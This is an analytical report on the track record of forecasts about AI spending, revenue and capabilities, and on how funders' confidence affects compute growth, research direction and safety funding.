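The consensus may also differ from what big investors privately believe. Madeleine Ronner, a fund manager at DWS, said in July that investment firms' own forecasts for 2027 were well above analysts' published forecasts (Masoni, 2026, *Among AI crowd, some investors position for slower hyperscaler spending growth*). If so, the table exaggerates how surprised the funders were.

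Forecasts of hyperscalers' capital spending in 2027 vary widely. In July, UBS, a Swiss bank, expected spending growth to slow to 25%, for a total of about $840 billion. By November, the consensus for the four largest spenders was $1.04 trillion, about 42% above their plans for 2026 (金融界, *杰富瑞：四大科技巨头2027年资本开支一致预期达1.04万亿美元*, 2026). Goldman Sachs' main forecast in June was $1.1 trillion, but it thought $1.4 trillion was possible if the companies used all the cash and credit they could get (龙, *AI弹药远远还没耗尽！高盛预计2027年科技巨头资本开支规模达1.4万亿美元*, 2026).

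The largest totals cover more companies. Telecompaper reports that TrendForce forecasts over $1.5 trillion for nine companies, assuming 60% growth, up from the 50% it expected earlier. Insider Monkey's *Morgan Stanley Says These 4 Companies Will Spend $1.6 Trillion* (2026) reports that Morgan Stanley expects about $1.6 trillion from eight companies.

At the other extreme, Christopher Wood of the investment bank Jefferies thinks the spending race may peak in 2026, or at least pause. Jefferies points out that lenders have started to charge more for the risk of financing AI. Every year since 2024, analysts have expected growth to slow sharply. Vanguard projects that spending will stay at $1.1–1.2 trillion a year from 2027 to 2030. If spending levels off in 2027, forecasters who predicted a slowdown every year will deserve little credit for getting the date right.

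### Revenue

Revenue forecasts matter more to funders, because they are paid back from revenue. OpenAI and Anthropic have both given investors revenue projections, most of which became public through leaks.

In early 2025 Anthropic's main forecast was for revenue of $2.2 billion that year and $12 billion in 2027, and its most optimistic forecast for 2027 was $34.5 billion, according to Reuters' *Anthropic sees revenue potentially soaring to $34.5 billion in 2027* (2025). Franzen (2026) reported in *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT* that the company took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, which was already more than its main forecast for all of 2027. Its revenue for the year reached $33.2 billion by the end of September, according to AP's *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026), nearly matching its most optimistic forecast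 for 2027.

OpenAI's forecasts were closer. Its revenue goal for 2025 was $13 billion, according to The Information (2025), and it made about $13.1 billion. But *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026) reported that the company's annualised revenue in November 2026 was about $50 billion, roughly 20% less than it had expected internally, which implies that it had expected about $62 billion.

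| Who | When | Prediction | Outcome | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | late 2022 | $1 billion in 2024 | about $3.7 billion | outcome 3.7 times as high |
| OpenAI | autumn 2024 | $11.6 billion in 2025 | about $13.1 billion | outcome 13% higher |
| OpenAI | early 2025 | $13 billion in 2025 | about $13.1 billion | almost exact |
| OpenAI | internal target, 2026 | about $62 billion annualised in November 2026 | about $50 billion | outcome 20% lower |
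| Anthropic | late 2023 | $850 million annualised at the end of 2024 | about $1 billion | outcome 18% higher |
| Anthropic | early 2025 | $2.2 billion in 2025 | about $4 billion or more | outcome at least 80% higher |
| Anthropic | autumn 2025 | $20–26 billion annualised at the end of 2026 | $68 billion, based on the third quarter | outcome about three times as high |

Anthropic's revenue was $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic says revenue surged 1,100% ahead of IPO* (2026). The company's 2025 outcome assumes that its fourth quarter was at least as good.

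OpenAI's miss in November is less damning than it sounds, because the target was much higher than the company's earlier forecast. In March 2025 it reportedly expected revenue of $29.4 billion for 2026. It will probably beat that, since its annualised revenue was already above $20 billion when the year began. Companies also sometimes set internal targets that they don't really expect to reach.

Annualised revenue is also an imprecise measure. Landymore (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* that OpenAI calculates it by adding income from active subscriptions to a projection, based on recent use, of what customers will spend over a year. Two companies with the same annualised revenue may therefore earn different amounts, and a busy month can make either look better than it is.

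OpenAI's forecasts of its costs have been less accurate than its forecasts of revenue. In September 2025 it reportedly expected to use up about $17 billion of cash in 2026, and it now expects to use up $45 billion. The British railway companies of the 1830s also misjudged their costs more than their revenue. Anthropic's growth slowed in the third quarter and it returned to an operating loss (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). Anthropic has also committed to spend $895.4 billion on computing and infrastructure, about 13 years of revenue at its current rate.

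OpenAI and Anthropic are also an unrepresentative sample. People pay attention to their old projections because both companies became enormous, and companies that do so will usually have beaten their early forecasts. Most venture-backed companies miss their projections, and a representative sample would also include projections from AI start-ups that have closed.

Anthropic's record of beating its forecasts could mislead investors. Its shares went on sale in November partly on the strength of a forecast that revenue would reach $190–200 billion in 2028, nearly three times its current annualised revenue. *Anthropic IPO valuation hinges on $190-200 billion 2028 revenue forecast, sources say* (Wang, 2026) reported the forecast in August. Anthropic may do better than it forecast again, but it may also have raised its forecasts by more than its prospects improved. OpenAI beat its older forecasts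 and then missed a newer one.

### Test scores and task length

The best set of scored forecasts of AI's abilities comes from the Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit that runs forecasting studies. Participants in its studies give probabilities in advance, as a test of calibration requires. In 2022 it held a tournament for 80 experts and 89 superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events.

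The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes how superforecasters and AI experts both underestimated AI's scores on competition mathematics problems, exam questions in many subjects and a test of reading long passages. Superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts gave it 8.6%. AI reached that score in July 2025. The participants expected too much progress in green hydrogen and in capturing carbon dioxide from the air, so they weren't pessimistic about technology in general.

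The Institute now runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly surveys AI scientists, industry leaders, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters. Their forecasts show how accurately well-informed people without large AI investments have predicted developments in AI, and whether those developments would have surprised almost anyone. Most of the panelists aren't funders, so their forecasts can't show whether funders are overconfident.

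In late 2025, LEAP's typical expert predicted that the best AI model would score 14% in 2026 on the hard part of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% by solving five of 15 problems. The forecast was clearly too low, but luck may have contributed a little to the score. A model that could solve 14% of such problems in the long run would solve five or more out of 15 about 5% of the time.

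The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes a LEAP survey from April and May 2026 that included a question about METR's measure of the longest software tasks a model completes 80% of the time. METR defines a task's length as the time it would take a skilled person. When the survey began, the best model could complete tasks of about 1.5 hours. Experts' median forecast for the end of 2026 was 3.4 hours, and superforecasters' was 3.5. On 8 May, while people were still answering, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

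| Who | When | Prediction | Outcome | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 2022 | 2.3% chance of an Olympiad gold by 2025 | happened in July 2025 | far too low |
| Experts in the field | 2022 | 8.6% chance of the same | happened in July 2025 | too low |
| LEAP experts | late 2025 | 14% on a programming test in 2026 | 33% soon after the survey | at least 19 points too low |
| LEAP experts | spring 2026 | 3.4-hour tasks by the end of 2026 | 3.1 hours by 8 May | 84% of the expected rise came before the survey ended |
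| *AI 2027*'s authors | April 2025 | speed of progress during 2025 | about 65% of the predicted speed | too high |

The May result was still slightly below the experts' forecast, but there were more than seven months of the year left. The experts also gave even odds that a model would manage eight-hour tasks by 2030. METR had earlier found that task lengths were doubling about every seven months. At that rate, models would go from three-hour tasks in May 2026 to eight-hour tasks by early 2027. The experts must have expected progress to slow a lot, or put little trust in the trend.

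Experts and superforecasters on the panel who answered in both summer 2025 and spring 2026 raised their estimates of AI's effect on society by 2040, and superforecasters raised theirs about twice as much as experts did. Forecasters should change their minds when they learn something new, but if their forecasts keep moving in the same direction, they are probably adjusting too little each time.

*AI 2027*'s authors made the opposite mistake. The truth in 2025 lay between the most prominent fast forecast and the typical expert's.

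### AI company employees and economists

In a study that finished collecting forecasts in February 2026, people who work at AI companies differed surprisingly little from economists in their forecasts about AI. The AI company employees might have been expected to be especially optimistic, since many own shares in their employers.

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) surveyed academic economists, AI company employees, AI policy researchers, highly accurate forecasters and the general public. Respondents estimated the likelihood of slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress by 2030. In the moderate scenario, AI could do nearly any freelance programming job that takes a person five days. In the rapid scenario, it would surpass people at most mental and physical tasks.

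In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), economists gave a 61% chance that AI progress would be moderate or rapid. AI experts, a group that combines company employees with policy researchers, gave 62%. The median member of every group expected the American economy to grow by 2.5% a year, a bit more than the 2.0% in typical government and private forecasts for the next several years. Karger and colleagues found much more disagreement within groups than between them.

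Most of the disagreement was about what very capable AI would do to the economy, and less was about how quickly AI would improve. An investor who has predicted AI's test scores accurately may therefore still be badly wrong about profits.

The study is weak evidence that working at an AI company makes people wildly optimistic about the economy. It included only 52 AI experts in total, and employees who agree to a long forecasting survey may be more careful than their colleagues. Executives who decide how much to spend may also think differently from their employees. Nobody can score the answers until 2030.

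### Funders and sceptics who named a date

Some funders have made bolder predictions in public. Elon Musk, who founded the AI developer xAI, said in July 2020 that AI would be vastly smarter than people in less than five years. In March 2024 he said that it would probably be smarter than any single person the following year. In January 2026 he moved the date to the end of 2026 or 2027, so by his own account his earlier predictions were wrong.

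Vinod Khosla, a venture capitalist, said in 2017 that radiologists would be obsolete within five years. In 2025, American hospitals offered a record number of training places in radiology. But Khosla's firm also invested $50 million in OpenAI in 2019, years before most investors had heard of it. His excellent choice of company and badly wrong timing fit the difference between discrimination and calibration, though one good investment and one bad prediction don't prove that he is good at the first or bad at the second.

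Masayoshi Son, whose company SoftBank is one of OpenAI's largest investors, predicted in October 2024 that AI would be 10,000 times smarter than people by 2035. There is no agreed way to measure that, so people may still disagree after 2035 about whether he was right.

| Who | When | Prediction | Outcome | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk | July 2020 | AI vastly smarter than people within five years | not by July 2025 | too early |
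| Elon Musk | March 2024 | AI probably smarter than any one person in 2025 | Musk later moved the date to 2026 or 2027 | at least a year too early |
| Vinod Khosla | 2017 | radiologists obsolete within five years | record number of training places in 2025 | years too early |
| Masayoshi Son | October 2024 | AI 10,000 times smarter than people by 2035 | not yet due | unknown |
| David Cahn | December 2024 | capital spending begins to stabilise in 2025 | rose by 73% | badly wrong |
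| Jim Covello | June 2024 | enthusiasm may fade if important uses don't appear within 12–18 months | AI revenue and investment both grew | can't be scored |

David Cahn is a sceptic who also funds AI, as a partner at Sequoia Capital, a venture firm that has invested in OpenAI. He is best known for asking in 2024 how AI would earn the $600 billion a year needed to justify the spending. He was setting a standard for success there, not making a forecast. But in December 2024 he also predicted that capital spending would start to stabilise in 2025, and it rose by 73%. Like the analysts, he underestimated spending, and he was more confident than the evidence allowed.

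Jim Covello, then head of stock research at Goldman Sachs, argued in June 2024 that AI was too expensive and couldn't solve problems complicated enough to justify about $1 trillion of investment. He warned that investors might lose interest, but only if important uses failed to appear, so no outcome could prove the warning wrong. If he meant that customers wouldn't pay for AI, he was more clearly wrong, since businesses now account for much of Anthropic's revenue.

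Some of Covello's doubts about the benefits have held up better. In results for the first quarter of 2026, about 54% of companies discussed AI and productivity, but only 11% quantified the gain from a particular use and only 2% quantified the effect on profit, according to the Goldman Sachs research that 龙 describes. Covello said in August, in Goldman Sachs' *Understanding the AI Investment Landscape* (2026), that investors were "demanding a lot more visibility".

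The optimists in the table expected AI to overtake people too soon, and Cahn expected the boom to cool too soon. It would be unfair to count only one of these errors as overconfidence. The forecasters usually didn't say how sure they were, but in December 2024 Musk put the chance that AI would exceed all humans combined by 2030 at about 100%. If that doesn't happen, it will be a much worse error than his forecast about 2025, which he qualified with "probably".

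### Few outcomes and shared causes

The tables contain fewer independent tests than they appear to. If each year's forecast were independent and equally likely to be too high or too low, three errors in the same direction would happen by chance a quarter of the time. The size of the errors and the decade of upward revisions make chance an unlikely explanation, but three years of forecasts are not enough to tell how accurate analysts will be when spending falls.

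Many of the errors also have the same cause. AI improved faster than most people expected, especially at programming. Customers therefore paid Anthropic more, Anthropic ordered more computing power, and hyperscalers built more data centres. *高盛测算：“AI第二阶段”的“资本缺口”要怎么补？* (赵, 2026) reported that the three largest cloud providers had about $1.69 trillion of unfilled orders at the end of June 2026, 152% more than a year earlier, and that a large part came from a few AI developers. Someone who was wrong about AI's programming ability in 2025 would probably have been wrong about revenue and capital spending as well. These errors are closer to one mistake than to three, and a single disappointment could reverse them all.

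Memorable predictions are also a bad sample for judging calibration. If 20 perfectly calibrated investors each make ten predictions with 90% confidence, about 20 of the 200 will be wrong. A journalist who collects only those 20 will have a long list of confident investors who were wrong, although none of them was overconfident. Critics of the sceptics can make an equally long list of the sceptics' failed predictions. The table of named people has this weakness, because Musk's and Khosla's predictions are well known partly because they failed.

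The most important forecasts can't be checked yet. Funders are betting on profits over many years, and the outcomes known so far mostly concern spending, sales and test results. A funder who correctly predicted Anthropic's revenue in 2026 could still lose money if costs keep rising as fast as revenue or competitors force prices down. OpenAI and Anthropic were already cutting prices to compete with each other in June 2026, according to 龙.

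### The missing study

No one has yet tested AI funders' calibration directly, by recording their probabilities in advance and then scoring them. The methods exist, since researchers at Duke University have done something similar with chief financial officers for years, and LEAP does it with AI experts. For a test of funders, someone would have to persuade venture capitalists, hyperscaler executives, lenders and fund managers to take part.

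Participants would answer questions whose answers will be clear within a year or two. They might give 80% ranges for the revenue of several AI developers, the rent for a given chip, or the share of a company's data centres in use, and probabilities that a particular borrower will default or a particular developer will raise money at a lower valuation. LEAP has already included one such question. In late 2025, its typical expert gave a 25% chance that leading AI companies' valuations would be $13 million per employee or less in 2026, and a 25% chance that they would be $21 million or more.

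Researchers could detect severe overprecision with a short list of questions. If a well-calibrated person gives ten independent 80% ranges, five or fewer will contain the truth only about 3% of the time. For someone as overprecise as the finance chiefs in the Duke surveys, whose ranges contained the truth 36% of the time, that would happen about 89% of the time. But ten questions that all depend on demand for AI aren't independent, so researchers would need questions whose answers have different causes and come from several years, preferably including a bad year.

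Researchers would also have to ask sceptical investors the same questions and include funders of companies that later fail. Anonymity would help, because an executive who privately gives a project a 40% chance of success won't want shareholders to know. Even then, the most confident funders might refuse to take part, and response rates might be as low as in the Duke surveys.

The study would be most useful if it also recorded what each participant invested. Researchers could then check whether overconfident funders spend more than well-calibrated ones, or whether both spend about the same because they fear falling behind.

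## How funders' beliefs affect the pace and direction of AI

A funder's forecast affects AI progress by changing a budget. The budget pays for computing power (compute), researchers use part of the compute for experiments and training, and the results improve the models. The effect can weaken at every step. Much of the data comes from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the resources going into AI.

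### From forecasts to compute

AI developers have to order compute long before they know how much their customers will use. Anthropic's finance chief, Krishna Rao, said that small changes in monthly or weekly growth compound into very different outcomes, and that the range one to two years ahead gets "really, really wide", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's CFO Reveals the Compute Gamble That Could Sink Any AI Company* (2026). Starting from the same revenue, a company that expects 12% monthly growth will plan for 38% more revenue in 18 months than one that expects 10%. If both buy compute in proportion to expected revenue, the more optimistic company will also order 38% more compute.

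Lenders' beliefs matter too, because lenders can finance compute before the revenue to pay for it exists. In November 2025 Anthropic had less than $9 billion of annualised revenue and announced a plan to invest $50 billion in American computing infrastructure. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt to that plan. Investors arranged much of that debt before Anthropic's revenue jumped in 2026, so the lenders were relying on a forecast, though the revenue did arrive.

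Spending has translated into computing power fairly predictably for several years. Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle together increased their capital spending by about 70% a year from 2023 to early 2026, according to Epoch AI's calculations from their accounts. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates that a dollar spent on AI chips buys 49% more performance each year. Together, these rates imply that computing power should grow about 2.5-fold a year (1.7 × 1.49), and the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown at about that rate since 2024. The match is partly luck, because much of the capital spending goes on other things, but it is reasonable to assume as a rough approximation that computing power grows in proportion to spending, after adjusting for improvements in chip performance per dollar.

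In the short run, suppliers can't make more, so some of any extra spending goes to higher prices instead of more compute. Rental prices for AI chips rose by about 30% in the first months of 2026. If funders spend 30% more and prices rise by 15%, they get only 13% more compute. Memory and electricity are two causes of the shortage. Memory now makes up 63% of the cost of an AI chip's components, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. A one-gigawatt data centre costs about $38 billion up front and takes about two years to build, and developers compete for the few sites that already have a large power connection and permits. When funders become more optimistic, their spending can therefore raise prices immediately but add most of the compute a year or two later.

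The Information, reporting on a discussion with executives from three smaller cloud companies, called capital the main bottleneck, while Epoch AI thinks financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit for the leading developers. Both could be right, because Google and the chip designer Broadcom have promised to cover part of the lenders' losses if Anthropic's payments stop, and a smaller company may have no such backer. In that case, a change in lenders' confidence would affect the smaller companies first.

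Much of the compute goes to companies other than the leading developers. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the five developers with the most compute probably used less than half of the world's supply at the end of 2025, and that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15–20%. The rest of the world's supply ran things like social media feeds and smaller companies' models. The leading developers also use much of their share to serve customers. Awesome Capital's *Compute costs more than talent in AI* (2026) cites Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent $9.7 billion in 2025, including $6.8 billion on compute for training and serving customers.

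OpenAI's computing power has grown about fourfold a year, but the world's total tripled in 2025. If OpenAI and Anthropic together started with 20% of the total and kept outgrowing it at that rate, they would use about 80% of it within five years. After that they could grow only as fast as the whole industry. For the world's total to quadruple every year, spending would have to grow about 2.7-fold a year even if chips kept improving, so $1 trillion in 2027 would become about $7 trillion in 2029. Funders' willingness to spend will therefore probably limit the leading developers more in a few years than it does now.

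Money can't quickly produce experienced researchers either. In 2025, Meta offered some of the best researchers enormous pay packages, which moved people between companies more than it increased the total number of researchers. AI may ease this shortage by doing some of the work, but one of the reports in Epoch AI's *AI software progress* argues that even millions of automated researchers might be held back by the difficulty of dividing up work and combining the results.

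### How much sooner AI would arrive

Nobody has measured how much of today's spending comes from overconfidence, so the following figures show only what a given amount of it would do. Suppose it raises spending by 30% once, and spending then stays 30% above the path it would otherwise have followed. If money turns into compute in proportion, then

years gained = ln(1.3) ÷ ln(yearly growth factor of compute)

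If compute would have doubled every year anyway, the extra compute lets developers reach any given level about 4.5 months sooner. If it would have quadrupled every year, they gain only about 2.3 months, because they would soon have had the extra compute anyway. At the 2.5-fold annual growth in Epoch AI's chip data, they gain about 3.4 months.

The gain is smaller if the extra spending lasts only a year. When purchases double annually, the latest year's purchases are half of all the chips bought so far, so buying 30% more that year raises the total by 15%, a lead of 2.4 months. A year later, the same extra chips add only 7.5% to the total, and the lead shrinks to about 1.3 months.

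Optimism that raises the growth rate has a much bigger effect. Compute that doubles every year grows 32-fold in five years, while compute that grows 1.7-fold a year takes 6.5 years to increase as much. The gap keeps widening as compute grows, and a 1,024-fold increase takes ten years at the faster rate and 13 at the slower one.

These calculations leave out software improvements, such as better algorithms and training data, which let developers reach the same ability with less compute. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a guess that the compute needed falls about tenfold a year, with an 80% range of twofold to 50-fold. An older estimate is threefold, and MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) puts it at 16-fold to 60-fold for companies catching up to abilities others have already reached. If software would improve at the same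 rate however much funders spent, extra money would matter less.

| How software improves | Gain from 30% more spending, if compute doubles yearly | Gain from doubling instead of 1.7-fold growth, over five years |
|---|---|---|
| only as fast as compute allows | 4.5 months | 18 months |
| threefold a year regardless of spending | 1.8 months | 6 months |
| tenfold a year regardless of spending | 1.1 months | 3.4 months |

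Some evidence supports the top row. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to reproduce an estimated 22,000-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. With small amounts of compute, they accounted for less than a 100-fold gain. Much of the rest seems to come from a few changes that help more as training runs get bigger, such as the adoption of the transformer (the design behind today's language models). But the researchers had to extrapolate from experiments far smaller than real training runs.

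Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, built a model in which software progress depends entirely on compute. It predicts the length of the software tasks that AI can complete, METR's measure:

task length = *F*(*A* × *C*)

growth of *A* = (*λ* ÷ *β*) × growth of *E*

Here *C* is the compute for training, *E* the compute for experiments and *A* the efficiency of the algorithms. The constant *λ* measures how much extra compute helps research, and *β* how quickly new ideas become harder to find. If training and experiments each take a fixed share of compute, and task length and compute have both grown at steady rates, then

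growth of task length = constant × growth of compute

These equations use logarithmic growth rates, so compute growth halves if it slows from fourfold to twofold a year. A task length that had doubled every seven months would then take 14 months to double.

Whitfill and colleagues checked one prediction of the model on two families of language models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. The models within each family use the same algorithms but different amounts of compute. Task length rose with compute roughly as predicted, although the gains levelled off somewhat for the largest models. Whitfill and colleagues describe this evidence as limited.

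They then applied the model to OpenAI's own 2025 projection of its compute spending, in which growth slows from about 2028. In that case, AI would reach a 50% success rate on month-long tasks in 2033 instead of 2029, and an 80% success rate seven years later than the past trend suggests. OpenAI may well spend more than it projected. The model also assumes that AI can't speed up its own development without more compute. If it can, a slowdown in funding would cause a shorter delay.

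### What investors fund in hot markets

Funders' beliefs also affect which ideas get tried. *Investment cycles and startup innovation* (Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf, 2013) followed 12,285 American start-ups that received their first early-stage funding between 1985 and 2004. It measured how hot the market was by counting the other start-ups that got their first funding in the same quarter.

A start-up funded in a busy quarter had a 35% chance of going bankrupt, compared with 20% for one funded in a quiet quarter. But start-ups from busy quarters that went public were worth about $54 million more than their counterparts from quiet quarters. They also had more patents, and later patents cited theirs more often. This pattern suggests that investors took bigger risks in busy quarters rather than merely lowering their standards, because lower standards alone should have made the successes smaller too.

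This evidence doesn't show that the risks paid off for investors. The average company that went public was worth about $300 million before it raised new money, so the extra $54 million is an 18% gain, while the share of start-ups that avoided bankruptcy fell by 19%, from 80% to 65%. Crudely assuming that every survivor gained value in the same proportion, the two effects would roughly cancel. Experienced venture capitalists had bigger successes in hot markets, but less experienced ones had no clear gain to offset the extra failures.

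A new technology could both attract money and be risky itself, so Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf looked for changes in venture funding unrelated to technology. They used the amount that buyout funds, which buy established companies, had raised five to eight quarters earlier. Pension funds often set one budget for buyout and venture funds together, so when buyout funds raise more, venture firms do too. The effects were larger with this measure, which suggests that plentiful money itself makes investors choose riskier start-ups. This holds only if buyout fundraising is unrelated to how risky new inventions will be up to two years later.

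An earlier paper by Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf, *Financing Risk and Bubbles of Innovation* (2011), offers an explanation based on investors' worry that a healthy start-up will fail because nobody funds its next round. Suppose one start-up needs a single further round and a more ambitious one needs three. If each round has a 70% chance of finding investors, the ambitious company has a 34% chance of getting all its money. To be an equally good investment, it must be worth about twice as much as the other if it succeeds. If each round has a 95% chance, it needs to be worth only 11% more. Investors who are confident that others will keep investing can therefore justify backing more original ideas.

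*How Resilient is Venture-Backed Innovation?* (Howell, Lerner and colleagues, 2020), which matched venture funding to 2.68 million American patents, found the reverse in recessions. Venture-backed companies produced 2.9 times as many of the most-cited 1% of patents as their share of all patents would predict, but the number and quality of their patents fell more in recessions than other companies' did. Early-stage deals dropped by about 30%, while late-stage deals hardly changed. The fall was similar across industries, which suggests a shortage of money rather than of good ideas. A later version, *Cycles, Clusters, and VC-Backed Innovation*, reports that venture capitalists in the main start-up centres moved their early-stage money to less innovative companies that were closer to making a profit.

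These studies support the view that abundant money leads to more experiments, whatever made it abundant. None of them measured overconfidence, and a market can be hot because prospects really are good.

### Where AI's money goes

Today's AI boom has a few enormous deals, unlike the busy quarters Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf studied, which had many start-ups. Venture funding worldwide reached $698 billion in the first nine months of 2026 even though the number of deals fell by 23% (Dominguez, *Global Venture Funding Hit $698B Through Q3 as Deal Count Fell 23%*, 2026). In the first quarter, OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Waymo and the data company Databricks received $195.6 billion (PitchBook, 2026), about 73% of all American venture funding. OpenAI and Anthropic together took 43% of the world's venture money in the first half of the year (Huxiu, *2026年前三季度全球初创融资达6790亿美元，美国风投资金转向AI算力与国防产能*, 2026).

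AI companies took 86% of American venture money in the first half of 2026, or $355.9 billion of $412.7 billion, according to SiliconANGLE's *US venture funding hits $412.7B in first half as AI deals dominate* (2026). Over the first nine months, their share was 82.7% of $515.8 billion, which implies about 69% in the third quarter alone. International Business Times' *AI is Taking Almost Two Thirds of All Venture Funding* (2026) gives a similar worldwide share for that quarter.

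The same figures imply that American companies outside AI received about $28 billion a quarter in the first half of the year and $32 billion in the third quarter, so their funding didn't shrink. The shares therefore don't prove that AI is taking money from other fields. Those companies might have received more without the AI boom, but nobody can observe that.

Corporate investors may steer AI towards methods that use a lot of compute. Huxiu reports that they account for 87.9% of the value of American AI venture deals, though such figures usually count the full value of any round a company joins. Cloud providers often combine an investment with a long contract for their computing capacity, and Nvidia put more than $40 billion into AI companies in the first four months of 2026. A researcher whose method needs few chips has less to offer these investors.

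AI research had begun to narrow before the current boom. In *A narrowing of AI research?* (2020), Joel Klinger, Juan Mateos-Garcia and Konstantinos Stathoulopoulos found that the range of topics in AI papers had stopped widening, and that companies worked on a narrower range than universities. Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson reported in *The growing influence of industry in AI research* (2023) that companies built 11% of the largest AI models in 2010 and 96% in 2021. Some narrowing is sensible when one method works much better than the rest, but it would be a serious mistake if that method stopped improving and few people had kept working on alternatives.

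Investors have funded some alternatives:

- Safe Superintelligence, which OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever co-founded, raised $5 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Sutskever has said that its technical approach differs from its rivals', but has given few details.
- AMI Labs, which Yann LeCun started after leaving Meta, raised about $1 billion in early 2026 for "world models", which learn to predict how physical situations change.
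- Unconventional AI raised $475 million in late 2025 to design computers that use much less energy.
- Periodic Labs raised $300 million in 2025 to train AI on the results of its own physical experiments.

These rounds total $6.8 billion, less than 6% of the $122 billion that OpenAI raised in a single round in early 2026. But that is a lot of money for unproven research, and cautious investors might not have provided it. The boom can therefore reduce the alternatives' share of funding while increasing the amount they receive. Some of these companies will need several more rounds before they earn much, so Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf's model implies that a loss of confidence would hurt them badly.

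### Money for safety research

There is no reliable total for spending on AI safety research. Companies do much of the work and rarely publish its cost, and people disagree about what counts. For example, making a chatbot refuse dangerous requests both improves safety and helps sell the product.

Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, was the largest philanthropic funder of work to reduce risks from advanced AI. It gave about $46 million to this work in 2023, according to Stephen McAleese's *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*. That figure, which includes policy work as well as technical research, was about 11% of the $433 million that Anthropic alone spent on compute that year. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure, so $46 million would have covered about ten hours of that spending. Philanthropists may give more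 now, but they would have had to increase their giving enormously to keep pace with that growth.

The Emerging Technology Observatory at Georgetown University estimated that about 2% of AI research papers from 2017 to 2022 concerned safety. This figure doesn't measure funding, and it leaves out work that companies kept private.

In July 2023 OpenAI promised its Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI more capable than people, 20% of the compute it had secured so far, over four years. The promise did not cover compute OpenAI bought later, so the promised amount would become a smaller share of the total as the company bought more. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of about 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips at the end of 2023 and 1.7 million two years later. If the promise covered roughly the 2023 amount, it came to about 20,000 chips, or 1.2% of the compute OpenAI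 had by the end of 2025. Fortune reported in 2024 that the team never received its full allocation.

A boom can increase safety spending while reducing its share of AI spending. How much the smaller share matters depends on whether safety research becomes harder as models improve, which is uncertain. Safety researchers also benefit from the boom, because they can study more capable models and use them for some of their work.

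### If funding fell sharply

Long contracts would keep some of the money flowing for a while. Anthropic has agreed to lease specialised Google chips for five years from a company that investors set up to buy them with $34.5 billion of debt. The lenders provide the money in about 16 stages as the equipment arrives, so they would have less at risk if trouble came early. Broadcom supports $30 billion of the debt, which also has first claim on the payments. The remaining $4.5 billion has neither protection and pays 8.5% interest in return.

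If Anthropic stopped paying after the lenders had lent all the money, and the chips sold for $15 billion, the protected lenders would get that $15 billion and Broadcom would owe them the other $15 billion. The unprotected lenders would lose their $4.5 billion. Broadcom would face this bill just as its customers were cutting orders, when it could least afford to pay. Google has made similar promises for data centres that developers are building for Anthropic with about $15.2 billion of debt.

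The hyperscalers could keep spending for longer because their older businesses earn so much. Their operating cash flow, the cash they earn before investing, has grown by about 23% a year. If they lost outside funding and could increase spending only that fast, growth would slow a lot but wouldn't stop. The table assumes that a dollar still buys 49% more chip performance every year.

| Yearly growth in spending | Yearly growth in new compute | Time for new compute to grow 32-fold |
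|---|---|---|
| 70% | 2.5-fold | 3.7 years |
| 23% | 1.8-fold | 5.7 years |
| none | 1.5-fold | 8.7 years |

A slump could make chips cheaper as suppliers competed for fewer orders, or it could slow the development of better chips. The hyperscalers' cash flow would also fall as AI developers cut their orders.

A collapse would probably leave AI development in fewer hands. The five largest hyperscalers already owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, by Epoch AI's count. They could buy failing developers or hire their staff, and governments might rescue companies they considered important to national security. The Great Depression provides some support for this conjecture. Independent inventors' patenting fell suddenly and stayed low, according to a study abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Crisis Innovation* (2020), although innovation overall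 was stronger than that decline suggests. But cheap second-hand chips could help universities and small companies, as cheap fibre helped internet companies after 2000.

An AI crash could hurt companies in other fields. Howell and colleagues cite research by Richard Townsend on the dot-com crash, which found that venture firms with heavy investments in information technology became more likely to stop funding their other companies, such as biotechnology start-ups. Firms that now hold mostly AI companies might do the same.

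There is little evidence about what would happen to safety teams if funding fell. Microsoft cut its ethics and society team in early 2023 while laying off 10,000 people, though it kept other staff working on responsible AI. But OpenAI broke up its Superalignment team in 2024, when money was plentiful, so a boom doesn't guarantee that such teams survive. A company short of cash might cut research that doesn't bring in revenue, or it might keep the safety work that its customers and regulators require.

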